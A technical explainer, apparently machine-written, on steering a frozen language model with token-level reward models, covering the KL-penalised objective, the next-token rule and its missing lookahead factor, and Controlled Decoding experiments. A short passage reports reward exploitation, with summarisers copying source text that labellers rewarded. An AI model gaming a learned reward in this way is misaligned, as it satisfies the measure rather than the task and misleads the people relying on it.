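# Controlled decoding with token-level reward models

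## Background: reward models and the trade-off with the base model

Methods for controlled decoding with token-level reward models steer a large language model as it generates text, without changing its weights. At each step, a second model, the reward model, scores each candidate for the next token. The sampler adds these scores to the language model's log probabilities and draws the next token from the resulting distribution. The main alternative is fine-tuning, which retrains the language model to produce the kind of answer people prefer. Both approaches usually start from the same objective, which is to maximize the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model.

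That original model is the *base model*. It generates the text, and its weights stay frozen during controlled decoding. Elsewhere, "base model" often means a model that has only been pre-trained. Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024) note in *GenARM* that in this literature, the base model has usually already had some supervised fine-tuning on good example answers.

### How a language model produces a response

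Language models work on *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, puts the usual vocabulary size at the order of 10,000 to 100,000. To choose the next token, the network reads the *prefix* (the prompt together with the part of the response written so far) and computes one number for every token in the vocabulary. These numbers are the *logits*. A logit can be any real number, positive or negative, so a function called *softmax* converts the logits into probabilities:

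p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

Here z_v is the logit of token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The log probability of a token is its logit minus a constant that is the same for all tokens, so adding 5 to every logit does not change the probabilities. Adding 1 to the logit of a single token multiplies its odds relative to each other token by e, about 2.7. A token-level reward changes the output in this way, by adding to the logits of individual tokens.

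The sampler draws one token from these probabilities, appends it to the prefix, and repeats the process until it draws a marker that ends the response. The probability of a complete response y = y₁ … y_T to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities along the way:

π_base(y|x) = π_base(y₁|x) · π_base(y₂|x, y₁) · … · π_base(y_T|x, y₁ … y_T₋₁)

The log probability of a response is then the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens.

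Many samplers first discard unlikely tokens. *Top-k sampling*, which *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) credits to a 2018 paper by Fan and colleagues, keeps the k most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities to sum to one, and samples from them. In reward-guided generation, this also saves computation because the reward model scores only k candidates instead of tens of thousands. The decoding algorithm in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) keeps only the k most probable candidates for every token it generates.

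### From human comparisons to a reward

A *response-level reward* r(x, y) is one number that scores a complete response y to a prompt x. Nobody knows how to write this function for qualities such as helpfulness, so researchers fit it to human judgements, mostly comparisons. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found in early experiments that people had trouble giving consistent scores on an absolute scale. Their labellers instead picked the best of four responses. The more common format today is the *preference pair*, which consists of a prompt, two responses, and a record of which response a person preferred.

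The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects such pairs to a reward. It assumes that the probability of a person preferring response y_w to response y_l depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y_w preferred to y_l | x) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. To train the reward model, one minimises the *Bradley-Terry loss* over the dataset, with y_w now standing for the response that the person did prefer:

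loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

The loss is 0.13 when the preferred response scores 2 points higher than the other response and 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower, so pairs ranked in the wrong order change the weights most. The reward model is often a copy of the language model with one extra linear layer that outputs a single number, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes.

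The loss depends only on the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to the rewards of all responses to that prompt doesn't change any predicted preference. The constant can differ between prompts, so rewards are only comparable within a prompt. If a response to one prompt gets a reward of 5 and a response to another gets 3, we can't tell from the rewards which is better.

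The quality of a reward model is also limited by the comparisons it is trained on. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, cite two projects in which annotators agreed with one another 68% and 72% of the time. Agreement doesn't guarantee good comparisons either. Ziegler and colleagues used 60,000 human labels to train models to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, and the models learned to copy whole sentences from the source. Copied sentences made up 71% of the sentences in the Reddit summaries and 98% in the news summaries. Labellers still preferred these summaries to human-written reference summaries 96% and 84% of the time, respectively. The researchers suspected that some labellers were checking for copying as a quick way to check accuracy.

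### The objective and the reason for the penalty

Given a reward and a base model, the standard objective asks for the distribution π over complete responses that maximises

E_π[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_base)

The first term is the expected reward of a response drawn from π. The second contains the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*, a measure of how far π has moved from the base model:

KL(π ‖ π_base) = E_π[log(π(y|x) / π_base(y|x))]

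This quantity is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It grows when π favours responses that the base model finds unlikely, and it is infinite if π can produce a response that the base model never would. The number β > 0 is the weight of this *KL penalty*; a smaller β lets the reward change the output more. (Notation varies. In the formulas of Rashid and colleagues β multiplies the reward, so their β runs the other way.)

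The usual reason for the penalty is that the reward model makes mistakes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a model that maximises the learned reward alone may exploit these mistakes. The reward model was trained on responses like the base model's, so its scores are less reliable on very different text.

Korbak and colleagues give another reason for the penalty, which would apply even with a perfect reward. Without the penalty, the best distribution puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or on several if they tie. The model then loses the variety of the original, which is undesirable in a chatbot however good its answers are. Ziegler and colleagues also relied on the penalty in their style experiments to keep the text coherent and on topic, because labellers judged only whether a continuation was, for example, happy or vividly descriptive.

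The penalty does not repair a reward that measures the wrong thing. It was active throughout the summarisation runs that ended in copying.

### The closed-form solution

The objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues derive in a few lines. Fix a prompt x and define

π*(y|x) = π_base(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ_y π_base(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

Dividing by Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Now write both terms of the objective as a single expectation and substitute this definition:

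E_π[r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_base(y|x))]
= −β E_π[log(π(y|x) / (π_base(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)))]
= −β KL(π ‖ π*) + β log Z(x)

The last term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only at π = π*, so π* is the unique maximiser. We call it the *response-level optimum*, and the value of the objective there is β log Z(x). Any other distribution π falls short of this value by exactly β KL(π ‖ π*). Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt multiplies the numerator of π* and Z(x) by the same factor, so it changes neither π* nor the preferences.

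The optimum reweights the base model's probability for each response by the exponential of the reward. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as a Bayesian update, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

To see what β does, suppose the base model can give only three responses to a prompt: A with probability 90% and reward 0, B with probability 9% and reward 1, and C with probability 1% and reward 2.

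| Distribution | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL from base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.11 | 0 |
| Optimum, β = 1 | 73.9% | 20.1% | 6.1% | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Optimum, β = 0.5 | 42.6% | 31.5% | 25.9% | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Optimum, β = 0.1 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% | 2.00 | 4.60 |

At β = 0.1, if one response's reward is 1 higher than another's, its odds relative to the other are multiplied by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. This β is realistic, since Ziegler and colleagues used it for news summaries, with rewards scaled to a variance of 1 on the base model's output.

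### Why nobody can compute Z(x)

Z(x) is easy to compute for three responses but infeasible for real text, because the sum runs over every possible response, and their number grows exponentially with length. Ziegler and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and, in the style experiments, continuations of only 24 tokens. That allows 50,257²⁴ sequences, roughly 10¹¹³, and both the base model and the reward model would have to score each of them.

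One can instead estimate the sum from samples, since Z(x) is the average of exp(r(x, y)/β) over responses drawn from the base model. This works when β is large. When β is small, a few rare responses with high rewards dominate the average. In the bottom row of the table, response C accounts for over 99.9% of Z(x), but a sample of 50 responses from the base model would miss C about 60% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimum by sampling and reweighting, but this became impractical at larger KL divergences.

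Comparing two finished responses does not require Z(x), because it cancels in the ratio. Generating a response is harder, because drawing the first token from π* requires the total weight of all the responses that begin with each candidate token, and those sums are nearly as large as Z(x) itself. Normalising over the candidates for a single token is easier, because the sum has only one term for each token in the vocabulary. Controlled decoding therefore uses the *next-token rule*, which samples each token with probability proportional to its base-model probability times exp(token-level reward/β). The token-level reward scores one candidate token given the prefix.

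### PPO, DPO and best-of-N

The established methods avoid computing Z(x) in other ways. *Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, trains a copy of the base model. The copy generates responses and the reward model scores them. From each score, the algorithm subtracts β times the log ratio of the copy's probability for the response to the base model's, then adjusts the copy's weights to raise the result. Over many rounds the copy moves towards π*, but it may not reach it. In a test with a known reward function, Ziegler and colleagues found a significant gap to the estimated optimum after 2 million sampled continuations, though longer training closed most of it.

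*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) dispenses with both the separate reward model and the sampling. Rafailov and colleagues solve the closed form for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_base(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) then substitutes this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss. The Z(x) term is constant for each prompt, so it cancels in the difference between the two responses' rewards, leaving a loss that can be minimised directly over a language model's weights. In the paper's 2023 experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, GPT-4 judged DPO's Reddit summaries better than human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's.

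*Best-of-N* does not train the language model. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, 2024) defines it as drawing N complete responses from the base model and keeping the one with the highest reward. This takes more compute at the time of use, since every query needs N full responses, and a good response that is rare under the base model is likely to turn up only when N is large. In the toy case, response C appears in about 4% of batches of 4 and in 63% of batches of 100.

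### Why keep the base model frozen

PPO and DPO are standard tools, and this kind of preference training is now one stage of a longer post-training process, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025). The most common reason to avoid them is cost. Rashid and colleagues point out that most users cannot fine-tune a large model, whereas the reward model can be much smaller and can serve more than one base model. Xu and colleagues, whose reward model is itself a language model that gives each token a reward, use the example of a team that has the resources to train 7 billion parameters but not 70 billion. The drawback is that the reward model must then run alongside the base model on every response.

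Another reason to keep the base model frozen is that one user may want caution where another wants maximum detail. Fine-tuning fixes a single compromise in the model's weights, and changing it means training again. With a frozen base model, the preferences are set by the reward model and β, which can change from one request to the next.

Sometimes a model must be steered without changing its weights because the provider does not release them. Token-level steering is then possible only if the provider exposes enough of the model's output. Decoding algorithms typically need the logits or next-token probabilities (Welleck, Bertsch and Finlayson, 2024, *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*). Best-of-N still works with a service that returns only finished text.

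## How the whole-response objective becomes a next-token rule

The response-level optimum π* assigns a probability to every complete response, whereas the sampler needs a score for each candidate token. One way to get these scores is to write the response-level reward as a sum of token-level rewards:

r(x, y) = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

Here r_t scores token y_t given its prefix s_t, which consists of the prompt and the first t − 1 tokens of the response. The base model's probability for the response is already a product over tokens, and the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials. The closed form for π* therefore becomes

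π*(y|x) = [π_base(y₁|s₁) exp(r₁/β)] · … · [π_base(y_T|s_T) exp(r_T/β)] / Z(x)

Each bracket involves only one token and its prefix, which suggests sampling the tokens one by one from the brackets. A bracket is not yet a probability distribution, because its values for the different candidate tokens do not sum to one. Dividing by their sum gives the next-token rule:

π_rule(v|s) = π_base(v|s) exp(r(v|s)/β) / C(s), with C(s) = Σ_u π_base(u|s) exp(r(u|s)/β)

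The rule divides by C(s) at each token, where C(s) is the base model's average of exp(reward/β) over the next token. The formula for π* divides only once, by Z(x), for the whole response. The rule therefore samples from a different distribution than π* in general.

### The one-step objective

At any single prefix, the rule is the exact solution to a smaller version of the original problem. Fix a prefix s and look for the distribution p over the next token that maximises

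Σ_v p(v) r(v|s) − β · KL(p ‖ π_base(·|s))

This is the expected reward of the next token minus β times the KL divergence of the next-token distribution from the base model's. The derivation of the closed form works here too, with tokens in place of responses. It shows that the one-step objective equals

β log C(s) − β · KL(p ‖ π_rule(·|s))

The rule is therefore the unique maximiser, and the maximum is β log C(s). *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) states the result for any context and any set of outcomes, so it applies both to responses given a prompt and to tokens given a prefix. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2024) proves the next-token version when the score is a prediction of the final reward.

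Other decoding methods fit the same pattern. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) describes each decoding step as choosing a distribution that trades off expected score against a regulariser. The regulariser can, for example, encourage diversity or limit the distance from a reference distribution. In the next-token rule, the regulariser is the KL penalty and the reference is the base model.

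The one-step objectives also add up to the original one. The KL divergence between two distributions over complete responses equals the sum of the next-token KL divergences along the response, averaged over responses drawn from π. So the whole-response objective is

E_π[one-step objective at s₁ + one-step objective at s₂ + … + one-step objective at s_T]

The rule maximises the one-step objective at every prefix, but this does not maximise the expected sum, because the rule does not account for how each token determines which prefixes come next. A token with a high reward can lead to a prefix where all the likely continuations are poor. Mudgal and colleagues remark that their token-level formulation is more restrictive than the response-level one behind PPO and DPO.

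### The exact next-token distribution and the soft value

The next-token distribution of π* follows from its definition. Take all the complete responses that begin with the prefix s, and ask what share of their total probability under π* belongs to those that continue with token v. Write sv for the prefix s extended by v. The constant Z(x) cancels in the ratio, as does the base model's probability of the tokens already in s, which leaves

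π*(v|s) = π_base(v|s) · E_base[exp(r(x, y)/β) | sv] / E_base[exp(r(x, y)/β) | s]

Both expectations are averages over the ways in which the base model could finish the response. The formula is simpler in terms of the *soft value* of a prefix:

V(s) = β log E_base[exp(r(x, y)/β) | s]

π*(v|s) = π_base(v|s) exp((V(sv) − V(s))/β)

This has the form of the next-token rule, with V(sv) − V(s) as the token-level reward. Given the soft value of every prefix, a sampler could therefore draw exactly from the response-level optimum, one token at a time.

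The soft value of a complete response is its reward, and the soft value of the prompt alone is β log Z(x), the highest value that the whole objective can reach. Zhang shows that for any prefix s in between, the soft value V(s) is the maximum, over all ways of continuing from s, of the expected final reward minus the KL penalty on the remaining tokens.

Suppose the base model finishes a prefix with a response of reward 2 one time in ten, and of reward 0 otherwise. The expected value of the prefix is 0.2 for any β, but its soft value is 0.22 at β = 10, 0.49 at β = 1 and 1.77 at β = 0.1. A large β heavily penalizes departures from the base model, so the sampler mostly continues as the base model would, and the soft value is little more than the average reward. As β shrinks, the sampler can steer more strongly towards the good ending, until the soft value is nearly the reward of the best outcome.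 Mudgal and colleagues' method, Controlled Decoding, uses the expected value in place of the soft value.

For real text, the soft value is as hard to compute as Z(x). It obeys a simple recursion,

exp(V(s)/β) = Σ_v π_base(v|s) exp(V(sv)/β)

but working backwards through it means starting from every complete response that begins with s. The alternative is to estimate V(sv) by letting the base model finish the response several times for each candidate token. For a response of 100 tokens, with 10 candidates at each step and 8 completions per candidate, this takes about 396,000 extra tokens if every completion runs to the full length. At small β, these estimates are as unreliable as the sampled estimates of Z(x).

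The formula for π*(v|s) also assumes that the prefix and the chosen token fully determine the next prefix, which holds for ordinary text but can fail for agents. Zhang gives a counterexample in which the model has only one possible action, after which a fair coin decides whether the reward is 0 or 1. Reweighting complete outcomes by exp(reward/β) would raise the chance of success from 50% to 73% at β = 1, although no choice of tokens can influence the coin. When tool outputs are random in this way, the response-level optimum may be a distribution that no next-token sampler can produce. The recursion must then also average over the tool's outputs, leaving their probabilities unchanged.

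### The factor that the rule leaves out

Comparing the exact distribution with the rule requires splitting the response-level reward into three parts: the rewards of the tokens already in the prefix, the reward of the candidate v, and the rewards of the tokens still to come. The first part is the same for every candidate, so it cancels. What remains is

π*(v|s) ∝ π_base(v|s) · exp(r(v|s)/β) · L(sv)

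L(sv) = E_base[exp((sum of future token-level rewards)/β) | sv]

The next-token rule keeps the first two factors and omits the third, L, which is the base model's average of exp(future rewards/β) after v is appended to the prefix. *Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) derives this formula for a general class of rewards that score unfinished responses, and calls L the *lookahead term*. It distinguishes sampling targets that include L, which match the optimum at every prefix, from "prefix-only" targets, which in general do not.

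No rewards follow the last token of a response, so L equals 1 and the rule is exact. For earlier tokens, L matters only if it differs between candidates, because a common factor cancels when the probabilities are normalised. If L is three times as large for one candidate as for another, the rule gives the first candidate one third of the correct odds relative to the second.

The missing factor also shows up in the normalisers. Multiplying the rule's probabilities along a complete response gives

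π_rule(y|x) = π_base(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / (C(s₁) · C(s₂) · … · C(s_T))

The numerator is the same as for π*, but the denominator is a product that depends on the response's prefixes instead of the constant Z(x). C(s) is large at prefixes where the base model's likely next tokens have high rewards. If two responses have the same reward and the same base-model probability, they are equally likely under π*, but under the rule, the one whose prefixes have larger C(s) is less likely.

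This gives another way to describe the rule. It samples exactly from the optimum for a different response-level reward, namely

r(x, y) − β log C(s₁) − β log C(s₂) − … − β log C(s_T)

The sampler already computes each C(s), so it can calculate how far each finished response deviates from the intended weighting, up to the constant Z(x). Sequential Monte Carlo methods correct the sample by generating several responses at once and using weights of this kind to resample them along the way.

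### A two-step example

In the following example, the vocabulary has two tokens, a and b, every response is two tokens long, and β = 1. The table gives exp(reward) for each token, so the token-level rewards are the logs of these numbers.

| Prefix | Base model: a, b | exp(reward): a, b | Product: a, b | C(s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.30, 0.20 | 0.50 |
| After a | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.09, 0.09 | 0.18 |
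| After b | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.50 |

The next-token rule divides each product by C(s). The first token is therefore token a 60% of the time and token b 40%. The second token is equally likely to be a or b, whichever token came first.

The optimum multiplies the products in the top row by the lookahead term. With only one token left after the first, this term is C at the next prefix, which is 0.18 after a and 0.50 after b. The weights become 0.30 × 0.18 = 0.054 for a and 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.100 for b. They sum to Z(x) = 0.154, so the optimum starts with a only 35% of the time. It chooses the second token the same way the rule does. Using the expected value instead of the soft value would lower the probability of starting with a to 27%.

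The two distributions differ because the reward model gives a a slightly higher reward as the first token, but the base model then adds a second a nine times out of ten, and that token has a very low reward. The rule accounts for the small gain at the first step but not the larger loss at the second. The next table splits the whole-response objective into its two one-step parts.

| Distribution | First token is a | First step | Second step | Whole objective |
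|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | −0.71 | −1.39 | −2.10 |
| Next-token rule | 60% | −0.69 | −1.31 | −2.00 |
| Response-level optimum | 35% | −0.82 | −1.05 | −1.87 |

The rule has the best possible result at the first step. The optimum scores 0.13 lower there but 0.25 higher at the second step, because it reaches the better prefix more often. It also does better on both terms of the objective, with a higher expected reward (−1.65 versus −1.67) and a lower KL divergence from the base model (0.22 versus 0.33). Overall, the rule achieves a little under half of the possible improvement over the base model.

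The optimum tends not to start with a because of the KL penalty, even though ab has the highest reward of the four responses (log 0.54). After a, the base model gives b a probability of only 10%, and raising this to 50% produces a KL divergence of 0.51. After b, the base model's probabilities already match the optimum's, so no steering is needed. At β = 0.1 the penalty has little effect, and both distributions nearly always start with a (98% of the time for the rule and over 99.9% for the optimum). A disagreement between the rule and the optimum at one value of β can therefore shrink or disappear at another.

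The rule can also be worse than no steering. Suppose exp(reward) after a is 0.1 for both tokens, and the rest of the example stays the same. The rule still starts with a 60% of the time, because the first step hasn't changed. Its whole-response objective is now −2.35, compared with −2.21 for the unsteered base model and −2.04 for the optimum. So maximising every one-step objective doesn't guarantee any improvement in the whole-response objective.

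### When the rule is exact

The rule matches the optimum if the base model's average of exp(r_t/β) over next tokens, C(s), is the same at every prefix. At the second-to-last token, the lookahead term for each candidate is C at the prefix that candidate creates. If C is the same for every candidate, it cancels, and the same argument then applies to each earlier token. In the example, the rule fails because C is 0.18 after a and 0.50 after b.

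If responses vary in length and C(s) is the same at every prefix, its value has to be 1. If it were 0.5, the product of normalisers would be 0.5¹⁰ for a response of 10 tokens and 0.5²⁰ for one of 20, so the rule would give longer responses too much probability. The values at individual prefixes may differ as long as their product is the same for every possible response to the prompt, and Zhang states the condition in this form for token-level rewards based on expected values. But there is no reason to expect the differences to balance out by chance.

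One kind of token-level reward always meets the condition. This is β times the log ratio of the optimal policy to the base model:

r(v|s) = β log(π*(v|s) / π_base(v|s))

Here exp(r/β) is the ratio π*/π_base, and its average under the base model is the sum of π*(v|s) over all tokens, which is 1. Zhang shows that β log(π*/π_base) equals V(sv) − V(s), the difference in soft value that appeared in the exact next-token distribution. Over a whole response, these differences add up to r(x, y) − β log Z(x), which is the original reward minus a constant for the prompt, so the optimum and the preferences between responses stay the same.

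Every response-level reward can therefore be split into token-level rewards for which the rule is exact, but finding that split is as hard as finding the optimum. A copy of the base model fine-tuned with DPO supplies log ratios of the right form, but adding them to the base model's log probabilities just reproduces the fine-tuned copy. The log ratios are useful for steering a different base model, but the corresponding probability ratios generally no longer average to 1 under that model.

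### How the reward is split matters

Many different sets of token-level rewards add up to the same response-level reward. They share the same optimum but give different next-token rules. In the two-step example, we can give the second token the whole reward and the first token zero. The rule then starts with *a* 50% of the time, and its objective is −1.92. This is better than the −2.00 of the original split, even though the first token now gets no guidance. If we use differences in soft value as the token-level rewards, the rule starts with *a* 35% of the time and its objective is −1.87.

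| Token-level rewards with the same total | First token is a | Whole objective |
|---|---|---|
| Original split | 60% | −2.00 |
| Everything on the last token | 50% | −1.92 |
| Differences in soft value | 35% | −1.87 |

Rashid and colleagues use the last-token split as an extreme example of what can go wrong in practice. With this split, the sampler follows the base model for every token except the last, when it can change little of the response.

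The usual preference data cannot determine which split is right, because the Bradley-Terry loss on complete responses depends only on each response's total reward. All three splits in the table therefore fit the data equally well. A method has to choose the split through either the form of the reward model or additional training on unfinished responses.

In GenARM, Xu and colleagues define the reward of a response as its log probability under a second language model, π_r, and use each token's log probability as its token-level reward. They prove that every response-level reward is equivalent to exactly one reward of this form, up to a constant for each prompt. They conclude that such a reward model can guide the base model towards any distribution that an unrestricted reward model could. However, the proof applies to the response-level optimum, not to the next-token rule that GenARM uses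 for sampling.

The two-step example shows that these can differ, because its rewards already have GenARM's form. At each prefix, the values of exp(reward) sum to one (0.6 and 0.4, 0.1 and 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5), so they form a language model's next-token probabilities. Even if training recovered this reward model perfectly, the next-token rule would choose *a* as the first token 60% of the time instead of 35%.

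The rule would produce the optimum with a different π_r, whose probabilities at each prefix are proportional to (π*/π_base)^β. In the example, this π_r gives a first-token probability of 35% for a, since the base model gives a and b equal probability at the start. After a, it gives 10% for a and 90% for b, as before. But the total rewards of the four responses would then change by different amounts, which would change the preferences between them. The reward of ab would fall from log 0.54 to log 0.32, slightly below the log 0.325 of ba and bb. The loss on complete responses would penalize this change and push the model back towards the original rewards. The form of the reward model therefore allows exact sampling, but training on the totals of complete responses generally leads to token-level rewards for which the rule is only approximate.

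## Controlled Decoding: predicting the final reward from an unfinished response

The soft value of a prefix is infeasible to compute for real text, but its *expected value*, the average final reward if the base model finishes the response from there, is easier to learn. The final reward of each response the base model generates is a noisy measurement of the expected value of every prefix of that response. *Controlled Decoding*, which Mudgal and colleagues released in 2023 and published at the ICML machine learning conference in 2024, trains a model on these measurements and uses its predictions as token-level rewards.

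### FUDGE: predicting a yes-or-no attribute

The direct predecessor of Controlled Decoding is a method by Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, for generating text with a given attribute, such as a formal style. Bayes' rule gives the next-token distribution of the base model, conditional on the finished text having the attribute:

P(v | s, attribute) ∝ π_base(v|s) · P(attribute | sv)

Yang and Klein estimated the second factor with a small classifier. They cut each training text at every position and gave each prefix the label of the whole text, so the classifier learned to predict whether the finished text would have the attribute, even if the prefix showed no sign of it. The sampler then added the log of the classifier's probability to the base model's log probability, but only for the 200 tokens that the base model ranked highest.

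With a perfect classifier and no cut-off at 200, this method is exact. If the reward is 0 for texts with the attribute and minus infinity for texts without it, then exp(reward/β) is 1 or 0, and its average over the base model's continuations is the probability that the finished text has the attribute. The log of that probability is the soft value divided by β, which is the score the exact sampler uses.

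Yang and Klein's experiments used GPT-2 Medium, a small model by current standards. In one task, the model had to complete a Shakespearean couplet with a line that fit the meter, rhymed and ended a sentence. FUDGE succeeded 44% of the time, compared with 21% for a fine-tuned model and 0% for the unsteered model. One line needed a rhyme for "fear" on the tenth syllable. FUDGE wrote "pretty" after the seventh syllable, so "clear" fell on the tenth.

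Another experiment showed why it helps to predict the ending. Models had to write about a topic specified by a list of words, and Yang and Klein counted the related words in each output that were not on the list. A method that added a fixed bonus to each listed word often repeated the list, and averaged 0.14 related words per output. The unsteered model averaged 0.22, and FUDGE averaged 0.59.

### The expected value and the per-token objective

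Controlled Decoding replaces the yes-or-no attribute with a numerical reward. Write W(s) for the expected value, to distinguish it from the soft value V(s):

W(s) = E_base[r(x, y) | s]

At each prefix, Mudgal and colleagues look for the next-token distribution p that maximises

λ · [Σ_v p(v) W(sv) − W(s)] − KL(p ‖ π_base(·|s))

The bracket is the *advantage* of p, the amount by which drawing the next token from p raises the expected final reward. The base model's own advantage is zero, because W(s) is the average of W(sv) over its next tokens. The number λ weights the reward instead of the penalty, so it equals 1/β. Their Theorem 2.1 states that the unique maximiser is

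π(v|s) ∝ π_base(v|s) exp(λW(sv))

This is the next-token rule with W(sv) as the token-level reward.

Suppose that p chooses one token after s and the base model writes the rest. The expected final reward is then Σ_v p(v) W(sv), and the KL divergence over complete continuations equals the divergence at that one token, since every later choice follows the base model. The theorem therefore gives the best change to a single token when the base model finishes the response. In practice, the sampler applies the rule at every token, even though W(sv) is the expected reward when the base model writes everything after v.

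Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) raise this as their main objection in *Q♯*, a method that uses the soft value instead. They show that steering by expected values does not generally solve the response-level problem, and in some simple cases fails to maximise the reward or to stay close to the base model.

Expected values ignore how much the outcomes vary. When β is large, the soft value is approximately

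V(s) ≈ W(s) + (variance of the final reward)/(2β)

A prefix with uncertain outcomes is more valuable to a sampler that can still steer towards the good ones. Suppose the previous section's risky prefix, which leads to a reward of 2 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, competes with a safe prefix that always leads to 0.3. Their expected values are 0.2 and 0.3, so Controlled Decoding favours the safe prefix at every β. At β = 0.1, the soft value of the risky prefix is 1.77. If both prefixes are equally likely under the base model, the optimum makes the risky one about 2.4 million times as likely as the safe one, whereas Controlled Decoding makes the safe one 2.7 times as likely as the risky one. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar counterexample to argue for a different training target.

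The loss from using expected values can also be small. In the two-step example of the previous section, using them gives a whole-response objective of −1.88, compared with the optimum of −1.87. The size of the loss depends on the spread of the rewards and on β.

### Two ways to train the scorer

The model that predicts W is the *scorer*. Mudgal and colleagues compare two ways to train it. In CD-FUDGE, the base model generates a response, the reward model scores it, and the scorer learns to predict that reward from every prefix of the response:

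loss = ½ Σ_t (Ŵ(s_t) − r(x, y))²

Here Ŵ is the scorer's prediction. The mean minimizes average squared error, so with enough data and a flexible enough scorer, Ŵ approaches the expected value. Mudgal and colleagues prove that the gradient is correct on average and that training converges under some regularity assumptions. The responses have to come from the base model, because another model would continue the same prefix differently.

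CD-Q instead uses the relation between neighbouring prefixes:

W(s) = Σ_v π_base(v|s) W(sv)

For a complete response, the scorer's target is the reward. For an unfinished one, the target is the right-hand side of this equation, computed from the scorer's current predictions. Using predictions as targets in this way is called *bootstrapping*, a standard technique in reinforcement learning. Each update treats the target as a constant, and over many updates, information about the reward spreads from the end of the response back to the beginning. CD-Q can learn from responses from any source because the average uses the base model's probabilities. But the base model has to run during training, and the scorer has to evaluate every possible next token.

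The two methods make different kinds of errors. In the example where one response in ten earns a reward of 2, CD-FUDGE trains on targets of 0 and 2, which scatter around the true value of 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.6. CD-Q averages the scorer's predictions over all next tokens, so its targets scatter less, but any error in those predictions enters the targets for earlier prefixes.

### Choosing single tokens or whole blocks

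The simplest way to use the scorer is to apply Theorem 2.1 at every token. Mudgal and colleagues also propose a blockwise version. The base model generates K candidate continuations of M tokens each, the scorer rates the K resulting prefixes, and the sampler keeps the highest-rated one. It repeats this until the block it keeps ends the response. If a block is long enough to hold the whole response, the blockwise version becomes best-of-N with N = K and the scorer in place of the reward model.

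Blockwise selection does not solve the KL-penalised objective, and it has no λ. The number of candidates controls the strength of steering instead. For a response of L tokens, Mudgal and colleagues bound the KL divergence from the base model by

(log K − (K − 1)/K) · ⌈L/M⌉

where the last factor is the number of blocks. Each choice among 6 blocks contributes up to 0.96, and one choice among 50 complete responses contributes up to 2.93. Choosing among 6 blocks three times therefore allows about as much movement as best-of-50, with far fewer samples.

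For equal K, blockwise sampling and best-of-N generate about the same amount of text. But the blockwise sampler can show the user its first block after M tokens, while best-of-N has to finish every response before it can return one.

### The experiments with PaLM 2

Mudgal and colleagues tested both versions with a base model and scorer that each started from PaLM 2-XXS, the smallest model in a family Google released in 2023. They varied the strength of each method and compared rewards or win rates at equal KL divergence from the base model. They measured the divergence over complete responses, which favoured methods such as PPO and DPO that optimise it directly. For best-of-K (their name for best-of-N) and blockwise selection, they plotted upper bounds on the divergence, which can overstate how far these methods moved from the base model.

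The first experiment rewarded long replies to Reddit conversations. Length can be measured exactly, so no method could gain from a reward model's mistakes. Blockwise CD-Q with K = 6 roughly matched best-of-50 in length and KL divergence. Steering token by token also gave a better trade-off between the two than DPO and IPO, a variant of DPO with extra regularisation.

Blockwise CD-FUDGE did much worse than blockwise CD-Q. To find out why, Mudgal and colleagues tested how well both scorers predicted the length of finished responses. CD-FUDGE's predictions were much noisier, which they suspect explains the gap. Taking the highest of K scores makes noise more harmful, because the block with the highest score is often one whose score is too high.

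The second experiment used a reward model for helpfulness and harmlessness, trained on human preferences between chatbot replies. A larger PaLM 2 model judged the results. Steering token by token improved only slightly on the baselines. Blockwise selection improved on them substantially with either scorer, but did not match best-of-K. In a third experiment, on summaries of Reddit posts, blockwise CD-Q beat IPO but again fell short of best-of-K.

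Blockwise selection also worked on top of fine-tuning. Mudgal and colleagues applied CD-Q to a DPO model without retraining the scorer. With 8 candidates per block, this gave about the same win rate and KL divergence as CD-Q on the original base model with 32. But with four candidates each, DPO with CD-Q only matched DPO followed by best-of-K. They also used the scorer with larger PaLM 2 models and combined the helpfulness reward with a length penalty.

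### How noisy the learned values were

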